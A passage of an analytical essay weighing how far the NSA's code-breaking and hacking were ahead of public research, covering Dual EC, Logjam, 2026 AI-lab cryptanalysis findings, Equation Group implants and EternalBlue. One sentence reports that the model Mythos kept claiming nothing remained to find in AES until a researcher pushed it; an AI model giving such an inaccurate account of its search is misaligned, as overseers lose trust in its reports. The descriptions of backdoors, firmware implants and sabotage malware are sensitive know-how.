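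It is more likely that Flame's team had a method that worked and saw no need to improve it than that an agency kept its best mathematics out of software an enemy could capture. Nobody outside was then known to be able to detect such attacks in a certificate, and Fillinger and Stevens point out that cautious operators could have used the free public tool available from 2009. Flame shows how good one team was at one task, and it may not have been the best that either government had.

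### What money could break

In May 2015 a group of academics announced Logjam, a set of weaknesses in how websites and private networks used Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which Williamson had also invented at GCHQ. The best published method for finding the secret exponents is the number field sieve. Nearly all of its work depends on the modulus, a prime number, and not on the particular conversation, so an eavesdropper can do that work once and then break each exchange that uses the same prime with fairly little computation.

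Many systems shared the same few primes. The Logjam team found that 37% of the million most popular websites supported the same 1,024-bit prime, and that 66% of the servers they scanned for a common type of private network preferred another. The team broke 512-bit primes and estimated that a state could break a 1,024-bit one. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (Fried, Gaudry and colleagues, 2016) relays their estimate that this would take hundreds of millions of dollars of special-purpose hardware. The academic record for an ordinary prime was then 768 bits.

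The NSA could afford this computation, and the Logjam team argued that leaked descriptions of the agency's attacks on private networks were consistent with it having done so. If the team was right, the NSA could read far more encrypted traffic than any university could because it had paid for a computation that others already knew how to do, without needing better mathematics. But the leaks were also consistent with the agency stealing keys from the machines that held them.

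### Planted weaknesses

A planted weakness gives whoever planted it an advantage that does not depend on being better at mathematics. The best-known example is Dual EC DRBG, a standard that NIST published in 2006 for generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point is easy, but working out which number it was multiplied by is very hard.

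The generator has a secret internal number s, and the standard fixes two points, P and Q. At each step the generator takes its output from sQ and its next internal number from sP. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

so one output reveals the next internal number, and with it all the later outputs. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, which only means trying up to 65,536 possibilities. Anyone who does not know d faces the original hard problem.

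Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. It remained a suspicion until September 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to Fried and colleagues, the documents described an NSA project that aimed to "influence policies, standards, and specification for commercial public key technologies", and the newspapers reported specific references to a backdoor in Dual EC. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC. In December 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that an unknown attacker had altered its products' source code and replaced the point Q. Juniper had chosen its own Q, but its use of Dual EC allowed an intruder to create a new backdoor by changing that point.

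Prime numbers can also have hidden weaknesses. In 1992, most experts on a conference panel thought it would be difficult to construct a prime with an undetectable trapdoor. Fried and colleagues later built a 1,024-bit prime that looked random but had a hidden structure, which they used to find secret exponents in a little over two months on a university cluster. This took about a tenth of the computing needed for the 768-bit record. They did not find any trapdoored primes in wide use, but many standards don't explain where their primes came from, so users would have no way to tell whether those primes have trapdoors.

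An agency's use of sabotage is weak evidence of how good its mathematicians are. Agencies do have a reason to use it when mathematics fails, since a cipher that thousands of outsiders have failed to break is probably hard for insiders too, and it is then easier to weaken a product or steal the key. But they were already using sabotage before the NSA's lead declined. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world.

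### What the Snowden documents leave open

The Snowden documents show that the NSA put great effort into getting around encryption by influencing standards, obtaining keys, and breaking into computers to read data before it was encrypted or after it was decrypted. They do not show a secret mathematical break of AES, or of RSA with long keys. Snowden said in 2013 that people could still rely on properly implemented strong encryption.

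This silence is only moderate evidence. The 2013 intelligence budget, also leaked, mentioned investment in groundbreaking cryptanalysis without describing it. A briefing paper on the agencies' decryption program told analysts not to ask or speculate about how it worked. Compartmentalization would have kept a great theorem out of most of the files Snowden could copy, even if its results appeared in them as ordinary intelligence.

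The NSA may have lost most of its lead. The lead fell from about 16 years for differential cryptanalysis to about three for SHA-0, and a state's attack in Flame was less efficient than the public one. But the record includes only cases that outsiders could check, so it may understate the lead. Before 1990, someone who judged the NSA by its disclosed successes would have missed differential cryptanalysis. The agency could still be well ahead in subjects that few academics study, or where progress depends on very expensive machines.

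The first reading is more convincing for ciphers and hash functions that many people have attacked in public for years. To hold a large hidden lead there, the NSA would have to keep finding what a much bigger open community misses, while using one of the same ciphers to protect its own secrets. The case is weaker for public-key cryptography, which rests on a few problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and one new idea could matter a great deal. The NSA's unexplained change of advice on elliptic curves in 2015 and the weaknesses that AI labs found in 2026 both concern public-key cryptography.

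## The encryption weaknesses AI labs found in 2026, and whether the NSA already knew

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks found by its model Mythos with little human help. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. Post-quantum schemes are meant to withstand a future quantum computer, which could break RSA and most other public-key methods in use today. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos needed about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing to find a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematical structure. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's appeal,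 which was its efficiency.

The other attack was on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of the usual ten. The best earlier method had to try 256 values of one unknown and look each up in an enormous table. Mythos devised a fingerprint that comes out the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker can skip that guess. Calculating the fingerprint takes extra work, but the attack is still 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one. It is useless in practice because the attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. At first Mythos kept reporting that there was nothing easy left to find in such a well-studied cipher, and a researcher had to tell it to keep looking.

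Mythos also broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. None of these attacks threatened a system in use. But the Anthropic researchers who worked on HAWK and AES were not specialists in those fields, and they spent far longer checking the AES result than the model took to find it. The NSA's advantage had always come partly from employing rare experts, and a company could now do original cryptanalysis with few of them.

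On November 30 Anthropic published a result on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. It attracted much attention, but computer scientist Steve Bellovin explained in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that an attacker would need a quantum computer larger than the universe to exploit the result.

### The findings the labs kept secret

More seriously, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. VandeHei reported that the labs and the administration had been discussing such progress privately since the summer.

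The findings became public on December 2, when the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited "recent discoveries" that AI companies had disclosed, as well as the existing worry about quantum computers. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries affected some systems in use but were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the advice.

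Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

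On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and still trusted its post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) pointed out that the statement seems to address the published work on lattices but not the private findings. NIST also promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older standards.

Two days later, the labs added that the secret weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and lay in mathematics that had "always existed". Both companies moved up the conversion of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. As of December 6, no government agency or lab had officially named an affected algorithm.

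### The pause and the proposed rules

On December 6 Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Anthropic had been holding off on the research since October, and Google's work had practically stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement described restrictions on access to the findings and new safeguards on their models, but did not mention a pause.

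The NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules for future work. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The agency was considering requiring that it see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

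A clearance requirement would be much more intrusive than the voluntary reviews of the 1980s. Governments often require clearances for work on state secrets, but they have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work because the government had classified it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

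Soghoian told Reuters that the policy would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. One of the sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by almost two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A pause can still be worthwhile if it gives organizations time to replace vulnerable systems, but it cannot keep a mathematical result secret for long if other developers' models can find it too.

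### What a 256-bit elliptic curve protects

Outside experts quickly focused on elliptic curves with 256-bit keys. The most common are P-256, a NIST standard, and Curve25519, which an academic designed. Browsers use them to agree on a secret key with a website, and messaging services such as Signal and WhatsApp have long relied on Curve25519. Software companies also use keys on such curves to sign updates, and cryptocurrency users use them to sign transactions. Anyone who broke these curves could read recorded conversations, impersonate a website or forge a software update.

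The security comes from the same one-way multiplication that Dual EC used. The user picks a secret number k, multiplies a publicly known starting point G by it, and publishes the resulting point, Q = kG. There are about 2²⁵⁶ possible values of k, but the best known general attack is much faster than trying each one.

The attacker calculates many points of the form aG + bQ, choosing a and b each time, and waits for two of them to coincide. Suppose that on a tiny curve with 101 points

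5G + 3Q = 20G + 8Q

Because Q = kG, this means 5 + 3k = 20 + 8k (mod 101), and the only solution is k = 98. Two points coincide surprisingly soon because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points, which is also why two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. With n possible points, the attacker needs to compute roughly √n points. If n is 2²⁵⁶, that is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines that each did a trillion steps a second would take about eleven billion years.

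Cryptographers therefore say that these curves have 128 bits of security. P-384, a larger NIST curve, has 192 bits. RSA needs longer keys because there are faster methods for factoring, so a 3,072-bit RSA key offers only about 128 bits. If someone finds an attack faster than the square-root methods, a 256-bit curve is weaker than its users thought, even if breaking it is still extremely expensive.

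### What outsiders read into the advisory

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, looked for clues in the NSA's instructions. The agency told operators to look for algorithms it does not approve. Its examples included every elliptic curve other than P-384 and P-521 for the usual purposes, and the signature method based on Curve25519. The examples did not include RSA, and the NSA accepted 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

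He had two other reasons. The NSA also listed pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about the same size. And it now allowed hybrids, which combine a post-quantum method with an older one such as Curve25519, after previously opposing them. Valsorda took this reversal as a sign of haste, since hybrids were the quickest option for many users. He also thought the attack must work on ordinary computers, because the agencies had not mentioned any major advance in quantum computers.

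Ryan Hurst, another security specialist, was more cautious. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026), he observed that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so he would expect the same choices whether or not anyone had found a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA had not described the listed algorithms as broken and had not approved any of them for national security systems in the first place.

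Hurst is right that the list alone proves little, but there is other evidence. Bruce Schneier had read the advisory much as Valsorda did, and then added in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken". He stressed that he did not know the details and that cryptographers call any algorithm "broken" if it is weaker than it should be. This would fit VandeHei's report that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A weakness in 256-bit curves is therefore the most likely explanation, though it rests on an anonymous source and on inference.

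### The NSA's change of advice in 2015

If elliptic curves are the problem, the NSA's past behavior looks suspicious. In 2005 it urged users to switch from RSA to the elliptic-curve algorithms on its approved list, Suite B. Ten years later it advised those who had not yet switched to avoid spending much on the change and to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. It said progress in quantum computing had shown that elliptic curves were not the long-term solution many had hoped for.

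The agency also replaced Suite B with a new list, known as CNSA 1.0, for information up to top secret. It kept P-384, dropped P-256 and restored 3,072-bit RSA. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes examined several theories about the change. A large quantum computer would threaten all three methods, so fear of quantum computers did not obviously explain why P-256 had "mysteriously vanished", as they put it.

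Wang (2026) argues in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the best explanation is that the NSA already knew an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves. It could then have protected its own systems while continuing to read other people's messages. As evidence, Wang notes that the new list required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA. He adds that Menezes now suspects the same.

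Most of this has a more ordinary explanation. P-256 belonged to the lower of Suite B's two levels, along with 128-bit AES and the hash function SHA-256. The NSA dropped all three in 2015, so it didn't single out P-256. RSA remains an oddity, but the agency said it had underestimated how long older systems would stay in use. NIST also began an open process to choose post-quantum standards and completed the first of them in 2024, which makes the NSA's stated worry about quantum computers look sincere.

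Wang's other historical arguments are weaker. He says that nothing came of the plans NIST announced in 2017 to standardize Curve25519, but NIST later approved Ed25519, a signature method that uses an equivalent curve. He also suggests that the NSA opposed hybrids because it knew the elliptic curve half was worthless. That would make a hybrid less useful, but no less secure than the post-quantum method alone. The agency said it objected because hybrids were needlessly complicated, which is at least as good an explanation. Valsorda found this objection more credible because the agency was willing to drop it in an emergency.

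His question about P-384 is harder to answer. If the NSA had only just learned of the attack, how could it be confident that nobody would soon extend it to a larger curve? It may not have been very confident. It recommended P-384 only as a stopgap, and it had probably had months to examine the labs' work. Still, an agency with years of private research would have found the decision easier.

### Surprise or rediscovery

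The labs may have found weaknesses the NSA did not know about, or rediscovered ones it had kept secret. Most of the public facts fit either account.

| Fact | If the labs passed the NSA | If they rediscovered its secret |
|---|---|---|
| In 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 and kept P-384 | It was removing a lower security level and preparing for quantum computers | It was moving its own systems off a curve it could break |
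| The agencies called the discoveries "recent" | Nobody had made them before | They were recent for the companies, and saying more would have exposed a secret |
| The labs said the weaknesses had "always existed" | This is true of any mathematical weakness | This is true of any mathematical weakness |
| The labs' progress "spooked" the NSA, which asked them to stop | It feared that China would steal a new attack | It feared the same theft, and the loss of a source of intelligence |
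| The NSA still accepts P-384 and RSA | It studied the findings for months and kept its existing advice | It had studied the attack for years |
| The NSA wants a first look at future findings | It expects to learn things from them | It wants to know when companies find what it already has |

The timing of the government's deadlines is better evidence. As Matishak and Martin report, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that gave agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. Six months later, the NSA wanted its own users to speed up immediately. If the NSA had secretly known of an attack for a decade, it would have had good reason to press for earlier deadlines in June, because it could see that AI models were getting much better at mathematics. The sudden change suggests that something surprised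 the agency, although this could have been the speed of the labs' progress rather than the attack itself.

Staying silent for a decade would also have put the United States at risk, because P-256 protected American banks, companies and civilian agencies throughout that time. Any rival that made the same discovery could have attacked them. The NSA's earlier silence about differential cryptanalysis didn't carry this risk, because the American standard, DES, already resisted that attack. The agency might have accepted the risk with P-256 if breaking each key took so much computing power that only a few governments could do it.

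A planted weakness is less likely than either of these accounts. The NSA supplied the seeds, or starting numbers, for the NIST curves, and after Dual EC some cryptographers wondered whether the agency had chosen them to create a backdoor. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers cleared the seeds of this suspicion in October 2026. Curve25519 did not come from the NSA, so if Valsorda is right that the new weakness affects it too, tampering with P-256 cannot explain the weakness.

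It is somewhat more likely that the labs overtook the NSA than that they rediscovered something it already knew. The case for rediscovery depends heavily on the 2015 list, which has a reasonable innocent explanation, and in 2026 the government acted as if its plans had suddenly become too slow. But an agency protecting an old secret would have tried to look surprised. The NSA could also have known a weaker attack, or seen a reason to distrust small curves, without having what the labs found.

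Neither account gives much support to the idea of a secret state AI program ahead of the labs. If the NSA had the attack by 2015, it was about eleven years ahead of the labs and would stay ahead of the public until somebody published the method. But human mathematicians would have found the attack, since no AI system of the time could do such work. If the NSA did not have the attack, then companies' general-purpose models found it before an agency that specializes in code-breaking. The agency might still have had a comparable model and not used it on this problem, but breaking encryption would have been one of the best uses for it.

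### Evidence that could decide it

Publishing the attack would help most in judging whether the NSA already knew, especially if it showed how the computation needed grows with the size of the curve. The NSA has relied on P-384 to protect top secret information since before 2015. If a wealthy state could also use the attack to break P-384, the agency almost certainly did not know about it, because it would have been leaving its own secrets open to China and Russia. If the attack makes 256-bit curves practical to break but 384-bit curves are still far too hard, it would look much more likely that the people who wrote the 2015 list knew about the attack.

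Even that result would not be conclusive, because any large increase in key size gives some protection against many possible attacks. The mathematics behind the method would be another clue, since the NSA is unlikely to have had an attack in 2015 that depended on theorems from the 2020s but could have found one that used only older tools. The labs have so far declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they made their discoveries.

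The best proof that the NSA already knew would be an internal document from before 2026, like the 1976 American memo that confirmed GCHQ's invention of public-key cryptography, which historians waited decades to see. The NSA's proposed rules could make the next case even harder to judge. If companies must show the agency their findings before anyone else, it can truthfully say it knew about a weakness before the public did, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it discovered the weakness itself or read about it in a lab's report.

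## How far ahead the Equation Group's hacking tools were

The NSA often gets around encryption by breaking into computers, but outsiders knew little about how well it could do this until February 2015. That month the Russian firm Kaspersky described in detail a group of hackers it called the Equation Group, named for their love of encryption algorithms. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) ranks them as the most advanced attackers the firm had seen. It does not name the NSA, but one of the code names the hackers left in their programs, GROK, also appears in NSA documents that Der Spiegel published.

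### Implants in the hard drive

The group had been active since 2001, and perhaps since 1996. It built implants, programs that stay on a victim's computer and give the attacker continuing access. EquationDrug, developed between 2003 and 2013, had at least 35 plug-ins for different tasks. Its successor, GrayFish, took control as Windows started. GrayFish kept its parts encrypted in the registry, where Windows stores its settings, so antivirus software had no malicious program file to find.

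Kaspersky was most impressed by a module that rewrote the firmware of hard drives, the built-in software that runs on a drive's own processor. Altered firmware survives wiping the disk and reinstalling Windows, and it can reserve a hidden area for stolen data. A computer can usually send new firmware to a drive but cannot read back what is already there. Costin Raiu, Kaspersky's research director, said in the firm's *Equation group the crown creator of cyber espionage* that this left defenders "practically blind".

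The firm recovered two versions of the module. The one dated 2010 worked on six categories of drive, and the one dated 2013 worked on twelve. Only a few victims had it, so the group probably saved it for its most valuable targets.

Public researchers did something similar in 2013. That summer the hardware hacker Jeroen Domburg demonstrated altered firmware on an ordinary drive, and in December a group of academics published a working backdoor. The NSA was probably at least five years ahead. The 2010 module came three years before this public work, but it was already version 3.0.1, and a leaked NSA catalog with pages from 2008 lists a hard-drive firmware implant called IRATEMONK.

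Kaspersky thought the technique was beyond nearly every other advanced group. The academics, who had used only public information and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works), thought moderately funded criminals could do the same. Both judgments are reasonable, because the academics compromised one model of drive, while the Equation Group supported a dozen categories and used commands that the manufacturers had never documented. The group may also have had help. The Moscow Times (2015) reported a suggestion that the NSA, which usually evaluates products for government buyers, could keep the source code it receives for that purpose. The NSA declined to comment on Kaspersky's allegations.

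### Fanny and Stuxnet

The Equation Group's Fanny worm dates from July 2008, and Kaspersky products first blocked it that December. Its main purpose was to map air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. When someone plugged an infected USB stick into an isolated computer, Fanny saved information about the computer in a hidden area of the stick. It sent this information to its operators when the stick was next plugged into an infected computer that was online. The operators could send commands back the same way.

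Fanny used two zero-days, flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. One let it spread from a USB stick, and the other gave it greater control over the computer. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, later used both. Kaspersky concluded that the Equation Group and Stuxnet's developers either were the same people or worked closely together.

Microsoft fixed the second flaw in June 2009, within a year of Fanny's creation. The USB flaw did not become public until July 2010, a lead of two years, but the group did not have it to itself for that long. Symantec's dossier on Stuxnet records that a variant of Zlob, an ordinary criminal Trojan, was using the same flaw by November 2008. Nobody recognized this at the time, so the flaw remained useful to the Equation Group.

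### A sabotage tool from 2005

A find in April 2026 showed that state sabotage software dates back to at least 2005. An anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked an NSA file listing programs that American hackers might come across on a target's computer. The note beside one of them, fast16, read "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelOne's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026) describes how the firm's researchers matched this name to an old program in a public malware collection.

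Someone had uploaded that program in October 2017. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that a SentinelOne researcher noticed it in 2019 but could not work out its purpose. He and a colleague eventually used AI to decipher it and found that it altered the results of high-precision engineering software.

Symantec's *Fast16* then identified two of the targeted programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The malware acted only when a simulation involved high explosives and the material's density passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and can reach 30 only in the shock of an imploding bomb. In one version, the malware lowered the calculated pressure in a straight line as density rose, so that it would be about 3% too low at a density of 31 and 99% too low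 at 60. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programs, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not find an error of 1% to 5% unusual, but might conclude that their design had failed. He thought the target was Iran.

SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet counts to 2010, when Stuxnet became public. But Stuxnet's developers registered internet domains for it in November 2005, about two months after the date in fast16's code, so Zero Day treats the two as parts of one campaign. Five years is still a fair estimate of the lead over the public, because Stuxnet was the first malware outsiders had seen that secretly falsified data about a physical process.

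None of these firms has shown that the Equation Group made fast16, though Zero Day reports evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally made it. The recovered version broke in by ordinary means, spreading through Windows file sharing and relying on weak or default passwords. But its makers had exceptional knowledge of how nuclear engineers used particular versions of two simulation programs.

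### EternalBlue and the Shadow Brokers

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they published some of the Equation Group's tools and offered to auction others. Analysts could confirm the tools' origin partly from a quirk in the group's code that Kaspersky had described the year before. In certain encryption routines, the group's programmers subtracted a constant where most published code added its negative, and the leaked files did the same. No government has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

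The Shadow Brokers' most damaging release, on April 14, 2017, included EternalBlue, an exploit that could take over a Windows computer through a flaw in an old file-sharing protocol, without the user clicking anything. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that one former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal". After learning of the theft, the agency told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, a month before the leak.

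Many organizations did not install Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue in time. On May 12, 2017, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread and demanded payment to unlock victims' files. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 hospital and other health trusts in England. In June, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House later estimated NotPetya's damage at $10 billion.

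The NSA kept a lead of at least five years in software that people used worldwide and researchers constantly examined. But once thieves had the finished tool, other states needed only weeks to use it.

### How long a flaw stays secret

Such a lead depends on how quickly other people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied this using rare data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which came from a private group of exploit developers they called BUSBY. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public. A quarter lasted a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

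They also estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. If r is this yearly rate and t is the number of years, the share that remains exclusive is

(1 − r)ᵗ

If 94.3% of secret flaws stay secret each year, an agency that started with 100 would still have about 75 after five years (0.943⁵ ≈ 0.75), as long as the software stayed in use.

This estimate is favorable, even on the study's own evidence. If flaws became public at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, only about 48% would remain undisclosed for five years. Part of the difference is probably because many of BUSBY's flaws became public in their first year, so a stockpile of older flaws loses a smaller share each year than a batch of new ones. The study also counted a flaw as unknown until someone disclosed it publicly, so a rival agency could have held many of the same flaws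 without affecting the figures.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rediscovery rates among more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers. It counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. The rate was 12.7% overall and ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. The first version put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher. The researchers revised them after gaining access to more bug records and removing automatically generated duplicates.

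These figures are not strictly yearly, and they come from a different population. People who report flaws to companies often use similar tools and look in the same places, while an exploit seller has reason to search where others do not. Herr and colleagues also looked at five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers leak and found that outsiders had already discovered one. They rightly warned against treating this 20% as a rate for the whole NSA stockpile, since nobody outside the agency knew how large it was.

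Logan Brown, head of the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, thought flaws lasted for much less time. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. Going by his experience, nothing would be left of a stockpile after five years.

*Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* also found short lives in most kinds of software. Flaws lasted 132 days on average in phones and 165 in desktop operating systems, but about three years in routers and other networking products. The researchers had to guess when each flaw began, so they used the date of the last major software update before its discovery. They also studied mainly flaws that attackers had been caught using, so their figures are weak evidence about flaws that an agency uses sparingly.

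Models such as Mythos can now find flaws in bulk, which could make all the older estimates obsolete. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of a stockpile becomes known to others each year.

| Assumed yearly rediscovery | Basis | Exclusive after one year | Exclusive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 94% | 75% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 87% | 51% |
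| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 78% | 29% |
| 50% | Illustration for AI searching in bulk | 50% | 3% |

To keep 100 exclusive flaws, an agency has to find about six new ones a year at the lowest rate and 50 a year at a rate of 50%. It can use AI for this too, but software makers can run the same models on their own source code and fix what they find. The agency may also lose flaws suddenly, because a company that searches an old product with a new model could find ones the agency has kept for a decade.

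Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US government officials decide whether to keep a software flaw secret or tell the software's maker. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if flaws last a long time and others rarely find them, even officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. The case for secrecy is weaker when others find flaws sooner, because an agency gets less use from each flaw and its own country faces a greater risk of attack.

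### Chinese groups with American tools

Agencies can also lose their lead by using their tools, because a skilled victim may capture and copy them. Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a hacking group that American prosecutors and security firms have linked to China, was using a version of the Equation Group's DoublePulsar backdoor by March 2016. The Shadow Brokers did not release DoublePulsar until thirteen months later.

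Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which combined two Windows flaws. The Equation Group had also used one of them, which Herr and colleagues could not have known in 2017. Microsoft did not learn of the other until Symantec reported it in 2018. Symantec thought Buckeye had probably captured the network traffic from an American attack and built its own version from it. Buckeye evidently had skilled engineers, because it would have had to reconstruct a working tool from fragments.

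In 2021 the Israeli security firm Check Point reported that a Chinese group known as APT31 had cloned an Equation Group exploit called EpMe. The exploit dated from at least 2013 and gave an attacker full control of a Windows computer he had already entered. APT31 cloned it in 2014 and was using its copy, which Check Point named Jian, by 2015. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, after the American defense company Lockheed Martin reported an attack. China could therefore use an American exploit for at least two years before the public knew about it.

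The Equation Group also reused other hackers' work. Kaspersky found that the group had captured an Internet Explorer exploit from the hackers behind the 2009 Aurora attacks, which Google traced to China, and used it against government users in Afghanistan.

These cases make the rediscovery rates less reassuring. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed did not believe that any of their flaws had become known through a customer's use or a leak. But the developers did not know about everything their customers did, and both Buckeye's tool and Jian went unnoticed for a long time. A study of public disclosures would still have counted a flaw as secret after APT31 had copied it.

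### Insight, engineering and money

Little of the Equation Group's lead seems to have come from ideas that outsiders could not have had. The firmware implant is probably the best example of early insight, but academics did something similar without secret information. Finding a flaw takes talent and sometimes luck, but thousands of people outside government do it. After finding a flaw, BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, although one exploit took 955.

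Making a hacking tool dependable can take much longer than proving that a flaw exists, which is all that some public researchers set out to do. The New York Times reported in 2019 that NSA analysts spent almost a year finding the EternalBlue flaw and writing the code to exploit it. Even then the tool crashed so many computers that, according to the Washington Post, it became known as "EternalBluescreen", after the screen Windows shows when it fails. The agency had to improve it because a crash can alert the victim.

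The Equation Group also needed a large organization to run its tools. Kaspersky counted more than 300 internet domains and 100 servers in the group's network. Operators first installed a small program to check whether a victim was worth watching, then either added a full implant or removed the infection. On one set of hacked forums, their code attacked only logged-in users and skipped visitors from certain networks in Jordan, Turkey and Egypt. Criminals could understand these methods but would seldom have reason to pay for such an operation.

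Tierney and colleagues give a rough idea of the expense. They estimated that the US Marine Corps would have to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to always have at least five working cyber weapons. Even in their easier scenarios, the Corps had to develop 20 exploits, implants or other components every year because older ones kept expiring. Many governments can afford this, and more easily than a hobbyist can.

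Fast16 depended more on specialized knowledge. Its developers wrote separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, apparently to keep up with the versions the target's engineers were using. Besides programmers, they needed physicists and good intelligence about a secret weapons program. No university researcher would have had all of these, so the tool's long absence from public research does not mean public computer science was behind.

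### Which tools became known

Kaspersky discovered the Equation Group partly by luck. Its researchers were studying another spying tool on a computer in the Middle East. So many groups had infected the computer that the researchers called it the "Magnet of Threats", and they noticed a module on it that did not belong to any of those groups. They later saw version numbers up to 13 for one of the Equation Group's programs but found only four of the major versions. Some of the missing versions could be better than the ones they found, and some American tools may never have reached a computer that anyone was examining.

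Still, the known cases probably make the typical tool look better than it was. Security firms gain attention by finding something unprecedented, as SentinelOne's title shows, and few readers want a report about a government exploit that failed. The choice to publish can also attract suspicion. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security firm Antiy, treated the fast16 disclosure as a show of American strength. But Antiy has its own national loyalties, and SentinelOne published enough technical detail for Symantec to check and extend its work.

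Failures leave much less evidence than successes. Kaspersky's antivirus blocked several of the Equation Group's attacks in 2013 and 2014, including one on the Tor Browser, but outsiders know about these only because the intended victims happened to use Kaspersky's software. One exploit development group told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its finished exploits went unused. The NSA has presumably also abandoned projects and lost the use of flaws that companies patched just before it was ready to exploit them. The leads of two to five years come from tools that were good enough to use and important enough for someone to analyze, so the agency's ordinary tools were probably less far ahead.

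## Computing power: what states own and what could be hidden

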